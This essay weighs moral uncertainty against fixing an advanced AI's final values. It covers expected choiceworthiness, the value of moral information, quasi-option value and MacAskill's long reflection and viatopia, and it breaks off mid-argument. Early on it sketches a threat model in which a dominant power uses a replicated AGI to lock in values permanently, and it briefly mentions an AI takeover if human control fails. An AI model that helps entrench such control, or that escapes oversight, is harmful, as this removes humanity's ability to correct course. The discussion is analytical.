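# Moral uncertainty and the case for postponing the choice of an advanced AI's values

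## The choice between settling an AI's values now and leaving them open

A person is morally uncertain if they do not know which moral theory is true and would still not know after learning every relevant fact about the world. For example, a government that could foresee every effect of a carbon tax might still be unsure how to weigh people alive now against people born later. Catholic theologians debated how to act under moral uncertainty from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century. Modern philosophers returned to the topic only recently. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) counted one earlier modern book and fewer than twenty articles that dealt with it at length.

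If people build an AI system powerful enough to shape the long-run future, someone will have to either decide what it should ultimately value or choose to leave that question open. They will have to make this choice without knowing which moral theory is true.

The decision matters more than most because it could be permanent. Past rulers always eventually lost control of the future because they died, their heirs wanted other things, and rebels or foreign rivals destroyed what they had built. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, would remove these limits. Suppose one country, alliance or company came to dominate the world and wanted to fix a constitution forever. It could train an AGI to enforce that constitution and put the police and military machines under the AGI's direction. It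 could store copies of the AGI's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places so that no single attack would destroy them all. It could also periodically reload the original copy to check that newer versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

The result would be lock-in, a state in which some set of values controls the future and nobody can change it. MacAskill takes the argument from "AGI and Lock-in" by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and adds that in some of the central cases the people in power could change course but never will, which has the same effect. He guesses that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. But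 *Weak point in "most important century"*, a follow-up to a series of essays on transformative AI, names lock-in as one of the weakest points of the series and calls the original treatment "pretty hand-wavy". Still, the choice of values would be grave even if lock-in lasted centuries rather than billions of years.

Developers cannot avoid the question by ignoring it, since they train their systems toward some behavior in any case. MacAskill expects companies to prefer predictable moral judgments close to the status quo, because those carry the least commercial and political risk.

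### Delaying an AI and deferring its values

Talk of "waiting" tends to run together three decisions that can come apart.

- **Delaying the AI** means building it later, or developing it more slowly. MacAskill's suggestions include mandatory safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI, and international limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year.
- **Giving the AI interim aims** means building it and putting it to useful work while people keep the power to correct it. AI safety researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts such interference. One example is a system that wants to reach its goal only if its user approves of how it does so.
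- **Giving the AI final values** means training it to pursue some moral view or set of ends for its own sake, in a form that people would find hard to reverse.

Moral uncertainty bears mainly on the choice between committing, which means giving an advanced AI final values now, and deferring, which means leaving them open for a better-informed process to settle later. This choice is separate from how quickly to build the AI. A developer could delay an AI for ten years and then fix its final values on the day it is ready, or build it as fast as possible and leave its final values open for a century.

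An AI with interim aims could work on vaccines while philosophers debated what its lasting values should be. The objection that waiting leaves people to die of curable diseases therefore applies much more strongly to delaying the AI than to deferring the choice of its values. Deferring that choice would still mean postponing some very large decisions, such as what to do with the resources of other star systems.

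MacAskill discusses an intermediate design, an AI that aims to do whatever is in fact good and keeps investigating what that is. He thinks its designers would have more room for error, because an AI with a somewhat wrong way of reasoning about ethics may correct it, while an AI with a somewhat wrong moral view will tend to preserve it. This design leaves the content of the AI's values open, but if nobody could later replace its way of reasoning, the designers would have settled that part.

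### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Reasoning about any of these options requires a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, and the leading one needs two terms. A credence is the probability that a person gives to a claim, here to a moral theory. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a given theory. The rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), is to choose the option with the highest choiceworthiness averaged over theories, weighting each theory by its credence:

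EC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)

Here EC(A) is the expected choiceworthiness of option A, C(Tᵢ) is the person's credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to that theory. The sum runs over every theory in which the person has some credence.

In the book's everyday case, Jane is at dinner and can have foie gras or a vegetarian risotto. She would enjoy them equally. The risotto is better on one theory she takes seriously and worse on none, so she has nothing to gain by risking the foie gras. If she slightly prefers the foie gras, she has to do some arithmetic. With invented numbers:

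- Credence 0.8 that animal welfare has no moral value: foie gras scores 1, risotto 0.
- Credence 0.2 that it does have moral value: foie gras scores −10, risotto 0.
- EC(foie gras) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2.
- EC(risotto) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.

Jane should order the risotto, even though she thinks there is probably nothing wrong with foie gras. Adding up the scores makes sense only if a point on one theory weighs as much as a point on another, and some philosophers deny that theories can be compared this way. MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC in this simple form only for theories that allow the comparison.

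Averaging in this way is the standard method for handling uncertainty about facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it can be applied to ethics too, even though a basic moral theory, if true, is true necessarily and not by chance. They give the example of a bet that pays a dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. That digit is not a matter of chance either, but a person who has not worked it out should give the claim a credence of 0.1 and pay up to ten cents for the bet.

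In their other argument, Sophie is sure that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, which is a question of fact, or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to do a lot of work to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken, which would be bizarre. This is the more persuasive of the two arguments because so many real moral doubts are mixed in this way.

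Some philosophers reject hedging between moral theories altogether. Brian Weatherson objects that a person who hedges cares about rightness as such, whereas a good person cares about what makes acts right, such as other people's welfare. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares about both. They also point to cases in which an agent takes a serious risk of grave wrongdoing when a safe and nearly perfect option is available. Such an agent seems reckless even if the act turns out not to be wrong.

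The same arithmetic applies to an AI's final values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has credence 0.6 in a moral theory T1 and 0.4 in a rival T2, and can give an AI value set A or B. A scores 100 on T1 and 0 on T2, and B scores the reverse. EC(A) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, and EC(B) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40. If the developer has to commit today, A is the better choice, but it has a 40 percent chance of leading to a permanent future worth nothing on the true theory.

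### The long reflection and viatopia

A risk of that size makes it attractive to leave the values open. The best-known proposal for doing this at the scale of a civilization is the long reflection, which MacAskill and Toby Ord have both promoted. It is a stable period in which humanity, safe from calamity, debates what the best future would be before trying to bring it about. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), it is the second of three stages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and comparable disasters to a very low level, then reflect, and only then fulfill its potential. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* opens with Ord's description of this period, in which people are "free to contemplate the range of futures that lie open before us".

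*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Wei Dai in 2019 suggesting that this should take "thousands or millions of years" and MacAskill in 2018 suggesting perhaps a million. The long reflection would keep open the choice among visions of the future, but it could hardly keep everything open, because a world that stays safe and undecided for that long needs some way to stop people who don't want to wait.

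MacAskill has since moved to a broader idea. *Viatopia*, an essay he published with the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would contain. The long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill thinks a society can recognise a good intermediate stage without knowing its final destination, just as lost walkers can know they should climb to higher ground without knowing where to go next.

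*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, adds a threshold for viatopia. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two alternatives. The first is utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims for it. Later generations have repeatedly found such ideals repellent. The second is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, with no larger picture. He thinks this would fail during the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain) because many huge problems would come at once and people would need a way to rank them.

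A viatopia would keep a wide variety of futures possible. William MacAskill's provisional list of its features also includes things that would help a society wherever it was heading, such as material abundance and very low catastrophic risk. It adds conditions under which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. A viatopia would therefore entrench a way of deciding while leaving the decision open, and any workable plan to postpone the choice of an AI's values probably requires some entrenchment of this kind.

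Unlike the long reflection, viatopia has no fixed length. MacAskill notes that superintelligent systems could think so much and so quickly that the reflection might not last long in calendar time. This matters because we would lose far less by waiting a decade than by waiting a million years. One reader of the newsletter doubted that any length of time would help, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to hold such a discussion and the rest agree on nothing significant, so the hope of a useful consensus is itself utopian.

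Institutions could also postpone permanent commitments piece by piece. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly held that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen years. Intelsat, the project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on definitive agreements opened five years later, and the agreements came into force four years after that. Starting with interim agreements helped bring in countries other than the United States.

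### The simple argument for deferral

The case for these proposals depends on moral information, which means any argument, experience or evidence that should change one's credence in a basic moral claim.

1. Nobody today should be confident about which moral theory is true.
2. The moral theories that deserve serious credence favor very different final values for an AI, so a wrong choice would lose a large part of what is at stake.
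3. Committing is hard to reverse, while deferring keeps the options intact for a later choice.
4. The people or processes that choose later will have better moral information, and will act on it.
5. The losses from waiting are small compared with the expected gain from a better choice.
6. Under moral uncertainty, one should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.
7. Therefore, one should defer the choice of an advanced AI's final values.

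The call for modesty in premise 1 has the strongest support. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ethics is hard, that intelligent and well-read people still disagree about it, and that people are overconfident in almost every field where psychologists can check. Experimental subjects who say they are 98 percent certain are wrong about 30 percent of the time. The moral common sense of past generations supported slavery and the subjection of women, and it would be surprising if the present generation were the first to get ethics broadly right. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill concludes, "Committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake."

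However, that record poses a problem for premise 4. It is evidence that whole generations can be wrong about morality, including the one that decides later. The argument depends on moral progress, or at least on a process more reliable than the present one, and doubt about present views is not a reason to expect either.

Decision theory gives some support to learning before acting. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) separates uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about one's own values, and proves that acting without first refining those values can be strictly worse than refining them first. In its basic case, a single agent both refines its values and makes the choice. People who postpone the choice of an AI's final values, however, may leave both tasks to someone else.

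### Committing to a best guess, or hedging

The obvious alternative to deferral is to commit to the best current guess. In the invented example, that guess is value set A, which a developer can reach in two ways. One is to apply MEC to the available commitments, which gives A 60 against 40. The other is to apply My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should follow the moral theory one has the most credence in. This rule doesn't require a common scale for different theories, which makes it attractive to anyone who doubts that such a scale exists.

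Its weakness is that the recommendation depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the developer notices that T1 is two slightly different theories, each with credence 0.3, and that both favor A. T2, with credence 0.4, is now the favorite, so the recommendation changes to B, although the developer is as confident as before that A is right.

The better case for settling an AI's values now rests on distrust of what might happen in the meantime, not on confidence in one's ethics. An obedient AI without settled values serves whoever controls it, and control may change hands. MacAskill, who favors keeping options open, acknowledges that refusing to lock in one's values can look morally reckless if it leaves room for a fascist regime to take over later. He also sees good values as insurance, because if human control fails and an AI takes over, a great deal will depend on whether it cares about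 anything worthwhile. A developer who is very unsure about ethics could accept all this and therefore prefer to settle on possibly flawed values now rather than defer a choice that the wrong people might make.

The other rival is hedging, which gives each of several moral theories a share of the resources or control. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate its appeal with a case. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would leave Anne with a welfare of 50, or Charlotte with 100. If Susan divides it, each survives with 49. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while dividing it has 73.5. Yet dividing it is slightly wrong on both theories, so Susan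 would never do it if she picked one theory and followed it.

A division written permanently into an AI's final values would still be a commitment. People could just as well hedge for a limited time and leave the rest open. Susan's division does so well because each theory ranks it just below the best option. It is much less clear whether each moral theory would rank a share of the future so highly.

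## How expected choiceworthiness puts a price on waiting

Leaving an AI's final values open makes sense only if a later choice would improve on today's by enough to make up for the wait. Near the end of their book, MacAskill and colleagues explain how to use MEC to calculate the size of that improvement. They borrowed the method from decision analysis, where businesses use it to work out how much to pay for a forecast or a survey. They knew of nobody who had applied it to anything except questions of fact.

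### What moral information is worth

The paper's opening example is a purely financial decision. Jonny has fifty ice-cream cones and makes a dollar on each one he sells. For $10 he can reserve a stall by the beach, where he will sell every cone if it is sunny and none if it rains. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely. His expected profit from reserving the stall is 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × (−$10) = $15, so he should reserve it.

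Suppose a perfectly accurate forecaster offers to tell him the weather in advance. Half the time the forecast will be for sun, and he will reserve the stall and make $40. The other half it will be for rain, and he will stay at home and make nothing. That averages $20, which is $5 more than he could expect without the forecast, so he should pay up to $5 for it.

Moral information works the same way. Its worth is the expected choiceworthiness of the decision a person would make with it, minus that of the decision they would make without it:

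V(I) = Σⱼ C(Iⱼ) × max_A [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) × CWᵢ(A)] − max_A [Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A)]

Here Iⱼ is a possible result of an inquiry, C(Iⱼ) is the probability the person gives to that result, and C(Tᵢ | Iⱼ) is the credence they should have in theory Tᵢ after learning it. max_A is the score of the highest-scoring option. The part after the minus sign is MEC applied today. To work out the part before it, the person imagines each possible result, finds the best option given that result, and averages the scores.

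Information is therefore worth nothing unless some possible result would change what the person does. If Jonny could sell forty cones even in the rain, he would reserve the stall anyway, and the forecast would be useless to him. It would also be useless if he were too lazy to act on it. Information is worth more when the stakes are higher. If every sum in the example were ten times larger, the forecast would be worth $50. An AI's values look like such a good case for learning first because, when the whole long-run future is at stake, even a slightly better choice is worth an enormous amount.

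In the book's main moral example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. She can give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets and provides one QALY (a quality-adjusted life year, roughly one year of life in good health) for every $100, or 100,000 QALYs in total. Or she can fund campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Every $100 lets 3,800 hens live outside cages, so $10 million would help 380 million hens.

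She is 99 percent certain that this has no moral value. She has 1 percent credence that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a QALY, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million QALYs. Their expected choiceworthiness is therefore 0.01 × 3,800,000 = 38,000 QALYs, well below that of the bed nets.

Suppose she could find out for certain whether the hens matter. She has a 99 percent chance of learning that they don't, in which case she would fund the nets as planned, and a 1 percent chance of learning that they do, in which case she would switch to the campaigns and do 3.7 million QALYs more good. The answer is therefore worth 0.01 × 3,700,000 = 37,000 QALYs to her. At $100 per QALY, she should be willing to pay $3.7 million for it on top of the $10 million she gives away. If her total budget were fixed, she should be willing to spend about 27 percent of it on learning what to do with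 the rest. MacAskill and colleagues invented her credences but say they could once have represented, in a very simplified form, the views of the leaders of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker.

In another of their examples, a person gives up time to learn more, which is closer to what deferral would involve. A bright student from a poor family can become a lawyer and improve the lives of twenty-two relatives, or work for a charity and save a hundred lives in developing countries. She is 95 percent confident that benefits to her family matter a hundred times as much as benefits to strangers, and gives 5 percent credence to the view that they matter equally. Given these credences, law has a slightly higher expected value, at 660 units compared with 595 for the charity. Yet perfect information would be worth 467 units, about as much as 28 years of legal work. If she has only forty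 years in total, she should be willing to spend a little over sixteen of them studying ethics.

MacAskill and colleagues do not recommend that she do so. She might learn most of what she needs in a few years. People also tend to achieve more late in their careers, so the years she would lose at the end are worth more than average. Likewise, a very high value of moral information would justify a very long wait before choosing an AI's values if nothing shorter would do, but it would not make a long wait necessary.

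### Sources that can be wrong

Nobody can buy a certain answer to a disputed moral question. The head of the foundation could, however, read what philosophers have written about animals. Suppose she thinks that majority opinion among philosophers is right about moral issues 90 percent of the time. She can then work out what reading them is worth:

- The chance that they side with the hens is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108. The first product covers the case in which hens matter and philosophers get it right, and the second covers false alarms.
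- If they do side with the hens, her credence that hens matter should rise to 0.009 / 0.108, or about 0.083.
- At that credence the campaigns are worth 0.083 × 3,800,000 = 315,400 QALYs, which is 215,400 more than the nets.
- Reading the philosophers is therefore worth 0.108 × 215,400, or about 23,263 QALYs.

If they side against the hens, she funds the nets, as she would have done anyway, so that result adds nothing. The same calculation with lower reliability gives much lower figures.

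| How often philosophers are right | Chance that they side with the hens | Her credence that hens matter if they do | Worth of reading them, in QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 37,000 |
| 90% | 10.8% | 8.3% | 23,263 |
| 75% | 25.5% | 2.9% | 2,989 |
| 70% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0 |

MacAskill and colleagues rounded the credences along the way. Without rounding, the middle two figures come to 23,400 and 3,000.

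The last row shows zero because reading philosophers who are right 70 percent of the time could not change her decision. If they sided with the hens, her credence would rise from 1 percent to 2.3 percent, but the campaigns overtake the nets only when it passes 100,000 / 3,800,000, or about 2.6 percent. She would therefore fund the nets whatever she read. On these numbers, reading starts to have value at a reliability of about 73 percent, and each further percentage point adds 1,360 QALYs.

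False alarms explain the steep fall. She starts out almost sure that hens don't matter, so if philosophers who are right 70 percent of the time tell her that hens do matter, they are still nearly 98 percent likely to be wrong. Only a reliable inquiry can give much support to a moral view that starts with very little credence.

### Quasi-option value

Economists reached a closely related result in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article of the same year, showed that leaving land undeveloped for now can have an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis omits. Economists call it quasi-option value, the value of what people learn by putting off an irreversible decision.

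The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives hypothetical numbers for a government that can clear a forest for farmland now or wait. The government knows what the farms would yield but not what the forest is worth. If it waits, it will learn whether the forest is valuable or ordinary. Clearing the forest at that point gives a total of 140 either way, while keeping it gives 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is ordinary. A government that waits can therefore get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. Clearing the forest today would rule out the 320, and promising today to protect it forever could leave the government with only 60.

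*The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) gives a real example of what such a wait can reveal. In a remote part of Mexico that was due for development, researchers found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year without replanting. A successful hybrid might save American farmers about $4 billion a year in seed and preparation costs.

Quasi-option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and learning, and any of these could be missing when a developer chooses an AI's final values. A developer who knew the true moral theory would have nothing to find out. One who could replace the AI's values at any time could install the best guess today and correct it later. And if no inquiry could make anyone's moral views more accurate, a developer who waited a century would have no better grounds for choosing. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing when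 people cannot resolve their ignorance. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the option to postpone has value only because people learn in the meantime, and that what they learn has value only because they have postponed.

In Fisher's notation the quasi-option value is

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where θ is the unknown fact, B₂(0, θ) is the later benefit of leaving the land wild, B₂(1, θ) is the later benefit of developing it, and E is the expected value. This is the average of the best choices minus the best of the averages, which is also the structure of the formula for moral information. MacAskill and colleagues have in effect put moral theories in the place of facts about the forest. The difference can never be negative, because a person who learns first can always go on to do what they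 would have done anyway. That guarantee holds for people who maximize an expected value, and some other rules for moral uncertainty lack it.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that acting now can be best even when the quasi-option value is positive. This happens when the project's net value exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to do the project later with no new information. A developer might therefore have a lot to learn by waiting and still be right to commit, if delaying would lose enough value. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where a government that puts off cutting emissions keeps its money but allows warming that it cannot undo.

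The theory also assumes that people learn the same amount whether or not they act. Fisher and Krutilla think this is reasonable for wild species, because scientists learn about them by studying them, not by clearing their habitat. But they also note that when people learn only by acting, developing some of the land for the information can be best, even if the development turns out to be a mistake. Ethics probably falls in between. People can work through arguments about the best future without creating it, but they may have to live under an arrangement for a while to learn what is wrong with it. A reversible trial could provide that experience without fixing an AI's final values.

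The result may also not extend to partial commitments. Fisher and Krutilla prove that the prospect of learning favors less development when the choice is all or nothing, but they credit the economist Michael Hanemann with showing that this need not hold when people can develop any fraction of the land.

Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more was over 75 percent of what people would pay on average for the improvements.

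All of these cases are about learning facts. The 1992 report *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* comes closer to ethics, finding that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation. But preferences can change without getting better. If people in a century want something different from an AI, their new preferences are moral information only if they are evidence about what people ought to want.

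*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014), the doctoral thesis behind much of the book, applies option value to ethics, using the example of human extinction, which is irreversible. Suppose a person has credence 0.8 that each new life makes the world one unit worse and 0.2 that it makes the world one unit better. If humanity lasts another two million years, with ten billion people born per century, there will be 2 × 10¹⁴ future people. On the person's current credences, extinction now would have an expected benefit of (0.8 − 0.2) × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10¹⁴ units.

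But suppose that 300 years of research would settle the question. If new people are bad, waiting would add 3 × 10¹⁰ of them, an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 2.4 × 10¹⁰. If they are good, waiting would save the entire future, an expected gain of 0.2 × 2 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹³. The expected gain is more than 1,600 times the expected loss, so even someone who thinks extinction would probably be a good thing has strong reason to prevent it for now.

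MacAskill adds that the research need not produce certainty. The people of the next few centuries are only about 0.02 percent of everyone whose existence is in question, and he puts the chance that our moral view will change in that time at 1 percent or more. These figures address worries about the length of the wait but not about the quality of the research. If the credences are 0.8 and 0.2 and the stakes are equal on both sides, an inquiry would have to be right more than 80 percent of the time for its result to justify reversing the decision.

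### Waiting in the two-theory example

The same reasoning shows how much deferring is worth. In the invented example, the developer has credence 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, and committing to value set A today is worth 60, while committing to B is worth 40. Suppose the developer can instead wait for an inquiry that will conclude that one of the theories is true. Let r be the inquiry's reliability, the probability that its conclusion is correct, which ranges from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). For now, assume that waiting itself loses no value.

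If the developer follows the verdict, the AI gets values that score 100 whenever the inquiry is right, and values that score 0 whenever it is wrong:

0.6 × r × 100 + 0.4 × r × 100 = 100r

At r = 0.8, waiting is worth 80, which is 20 more than committing to A. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. The developer should wait as long as the delay itself lowers expected choiceworthiness by less than 20.

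| Reliability r | Chance that the inquiry names T2 | Credence in T2 if it does | Worth of waiting | Gain over committing to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 100 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 70 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 60 | 0 |

At r = 0.6 the gain disappears. If the inquiry pointed to T2, the two theories would be equally probable, and the developer would have no reason to prefer B. If the inquiry were any less reliable, T1 would remain more probable even after a result against it. The developer would give the AI value set A regardless, and could have done so at the start. A developer who had permanently handed over the decision could not disregard an unreliable inquiry in this way. If the later deciders followed an inquiry with r = 0.5, the result would be worth 50, ten points less than committing today.

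In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the inquiry's reliability, r, exceeds the developer's credence in the theory they favor. If their credence in T1 were 0.9 and everything else stayed the same, committing to A would be worth 90, so only an inquiry with r above 0.9 would be worth waiting for. If their credence were split evenly between the theories, any inquiry with r above 0.5 would be worth waiting for. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on uncertainty about ethics, which the argument for deferral assumes from the start.

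The foundation's head seems to be an exception to this pattern, since she was 99 percent sure that hens don't matter but could still gain from philosophers who were right only 75 percent of the time. Her case differs in its stakes. If hens matter, the campaigns do 38 times as much good as the nets, so even a small rise in her credence that they matter can change her decision. In the two-theory example, each theory has 100 points at stake, and putting the theories on a different common scale would change the break-even point.

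### How reliable moral inquiry is

These calculations depend more on r than on anything else, and nobody has measured it. There is no agreed list of moral truths to check philosophers' views against.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest starting from experience. People who have studied ethics can ask themselves how many months they spent on it, how often they changed their minds, and how much better their decisions became as a result. Others can ask them the same questions. The book notes that arguments sometimes change people's views a great deal. Many who thought that giving away a large part of their income was admirable but optional have come to see it as a duty. MacAskill writes in his thesis that he once had very high credence that eating factory-farmed animals for pleasure was permissible, and that philosophical arguments left him with very high credence that it was seriously wrong.

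Christian Tarsney objected that changes like these may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. Someone who swings from one strong conviction to its opposite may be too sure both times. MacAskill and colleagues agree that people probably often react too strongly to new moral arguments. But overconfidence can also make people cling to views they should have dropped, and self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo add to this. They add that people who study moral philosophy meet more arguments, and so more evidence, than they otherwise would. They also point out that some views are more common among philosophers, who are much more likely than the general public to think eating factory-farmed meat is wrong.

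This reply makes it plausible that some changes of mind come from learning, but it gives no figure for r. Counting changes of mind could even mislead, because a field that keeps overturning people's convictions may be making discoveries or may just be noisy. In both tables above, a less reliable inquiry contradicts the person's initial belief more often. Philosophers who were right 70 percent of the time would be thirty times as likely to tell the foundation's head that hens matter as philosophers who were always right. The book's method counts only changes that the evidence warrants, but picking those out would already require knowing a good deal about how reliable the inquiry was.

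The distinctive views of philosophers are weak evidence too. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) covers 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, and finds that the ethicists had somewhat stricter moral views on some issues. Studying ethics may have taught them something, but people with strict moral views may also be more likely to become ethicists.

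Some experiments test philosophers' judgments more directly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases involved familiar distinctions, such as that between harming someone by acting and by failing to act. The order affected all the groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

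Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) later tried to eliminate these effects in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*. They used the trolley problem, which asks whether one may sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley, and a puzzle about an epidemic, which people tend to answer differently when its outcomes are described as lives saved rather than as deaths. Order and wording swayed philosophers as easily as other academics. Making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions and descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects either. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, researchers have since confirmed the findings about order.

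A person whose answer depends on the order of the questions must be wrong in at least one order, so these results limit how far anyone should trust a single philosopher's reaction to a single case. They are weaker evidence about a long inquiry by many people. Errors caused by the order in which each person met the cases should partly cancel out across a large group, though biases that everyone shares would not, and a few moments of reflection in an experiment are a poor substitute for decades of argument. The effect on general principles is more worrying for anyone choosing an AI's values, because such a choice would probably rest on principles. Tobia et al., who discuss the 2012 study among others, say the evidence that philosophers' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's is limited.

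MacAskill and colleagues find history more encouraging. They say Locke influenced the American Revolution, Mill the women's suffrage movement, Marx the birth of socialism and communism, and Singer the animal rights movement, and they find it hard to deny that ethics has made significant progress in the last few hundred years. Their examples are good evidence that moral philosophy changes the world, but weaker evidence that the changes are good, since few people would approve of all of them. MacAskill concedes in the thesis that a philosopher who spreads attractive but bad arguments could do great harm.

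Their observation that hardly anyone has tried is more persuasive. They estimate that the world spends less than 0.05 percent of its annual income on the question of what we ought to do. The record so far is therefore the work of very few people, and a civilization that put serious effort into ethics might do much better. Still, on the present evidence, a developer could defend expecting an inquiry with r = 0.8 or one with r = 0.55, even though in the example above waiting is worth 20 points in the first case and nothing in the second.

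MacAskill argues that the method requires only that moral claims can be true or false in some sense and that there can be better or worse evidence about them, so r can have a meaning even without objective moral truths. On a subjectivist view, for example, the moral truth for a person might be what they would want themselves to want if they were fully rational, and few people know what that is. He thinks a subjectivist should be more optimistic about inquiry, because working out what one really values is easier than discovering a truth that is independent of everyone. But he also notes that the views that best fit two people's deepest desires may be very different. If subjectivism is true, later deciders could inquire very well into their own values and still give the AI values that its original developer would reject after equally careful thought.

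## Whether every rule for moral uncertainty favors learning first

The guarantee that learning first never lowers expected value comes from a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for a person who maximizes it. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is.

Suppose option A is best today. After any result of the inquiry, the person will choose something at least as good as A given that result. A's average score over all possible results is its score today, so choosing after the inquiry cannot score lower on average than choosing A now.

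The theorem assumes that the information is free, that getting it doesn't change the options, and that the person revises their credences correctly and knows what they have learned. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, points out that the theorem also covers only people who are certain they will maximize expected utility. Someone who doubts whether that is the right way to decide cannot be certain they will do it. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, adds a converse, due to Peter Wakker, that people who follow any rule other than maximizing expected utility will sometimes turn down free information about the facts.

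### Consulting an oracle

Russell tests whether the guarantee extends to learning which theory is true. In his example, Rita can keep a sticker, worth 32 to her, or bet it on a fair coin toss for a mug worth 96. She is unsure how to treat risk. On the ordinary theory, the gamble is worth its expected utility, 0.5 × 96 = 48, so she should take it. On a risk-averse theory, each possible gain is weighted by the square of its probability, so the gamble is worth 0.5² × 96 = 24 and she should keep the sticker. She thinks the two theories are equally likely to be correct.

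An oracle offers to tell her, for free, which theory is correct. If she accepts, she will gamble on hearing that it is the ordinary theory and keep the sticker on hearing that it is the risk-averse one. That gives her a one in four chance of 96, a one in four chance of 0, and a one in two chance of 32. On the ordinary theory, accepting is worth 0.25 × 96 + 0.5 × 32 = 40. On the risk-averse theory, it is worth 0.75² × 32 + 0.25² × 64 = 22, because she has a 0.75 chance of getting at least 32 and a 0.25 chance of getting 64 more.

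| Option | Ordinary theory | Risk-averse theory | Plain average | Average with each theory judged only where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Keep the sticker | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Both theories rank asking the oracle below gambling. Under any rule that follows the theories whenever they agree, Rita should therefore refuse free and infallible advice about which theory is correct. On a plain average of their scores, asking the oracle is the worst of the three options.

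Russell traces the problem to what goes into the scores. The ordinary theory's 40 includes cases in which that theory is false and Rita rightly keeps her sticker, which it counts as a missed opportunity. She has no reason to care how a theory scores cases in which it is false. Russell's solution, which Abelard Podgorski had also proposed, is to score each option on a theory only on the supposition that the theory is true, and then to average:

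ECC(A) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(A | Tᵢ is true)

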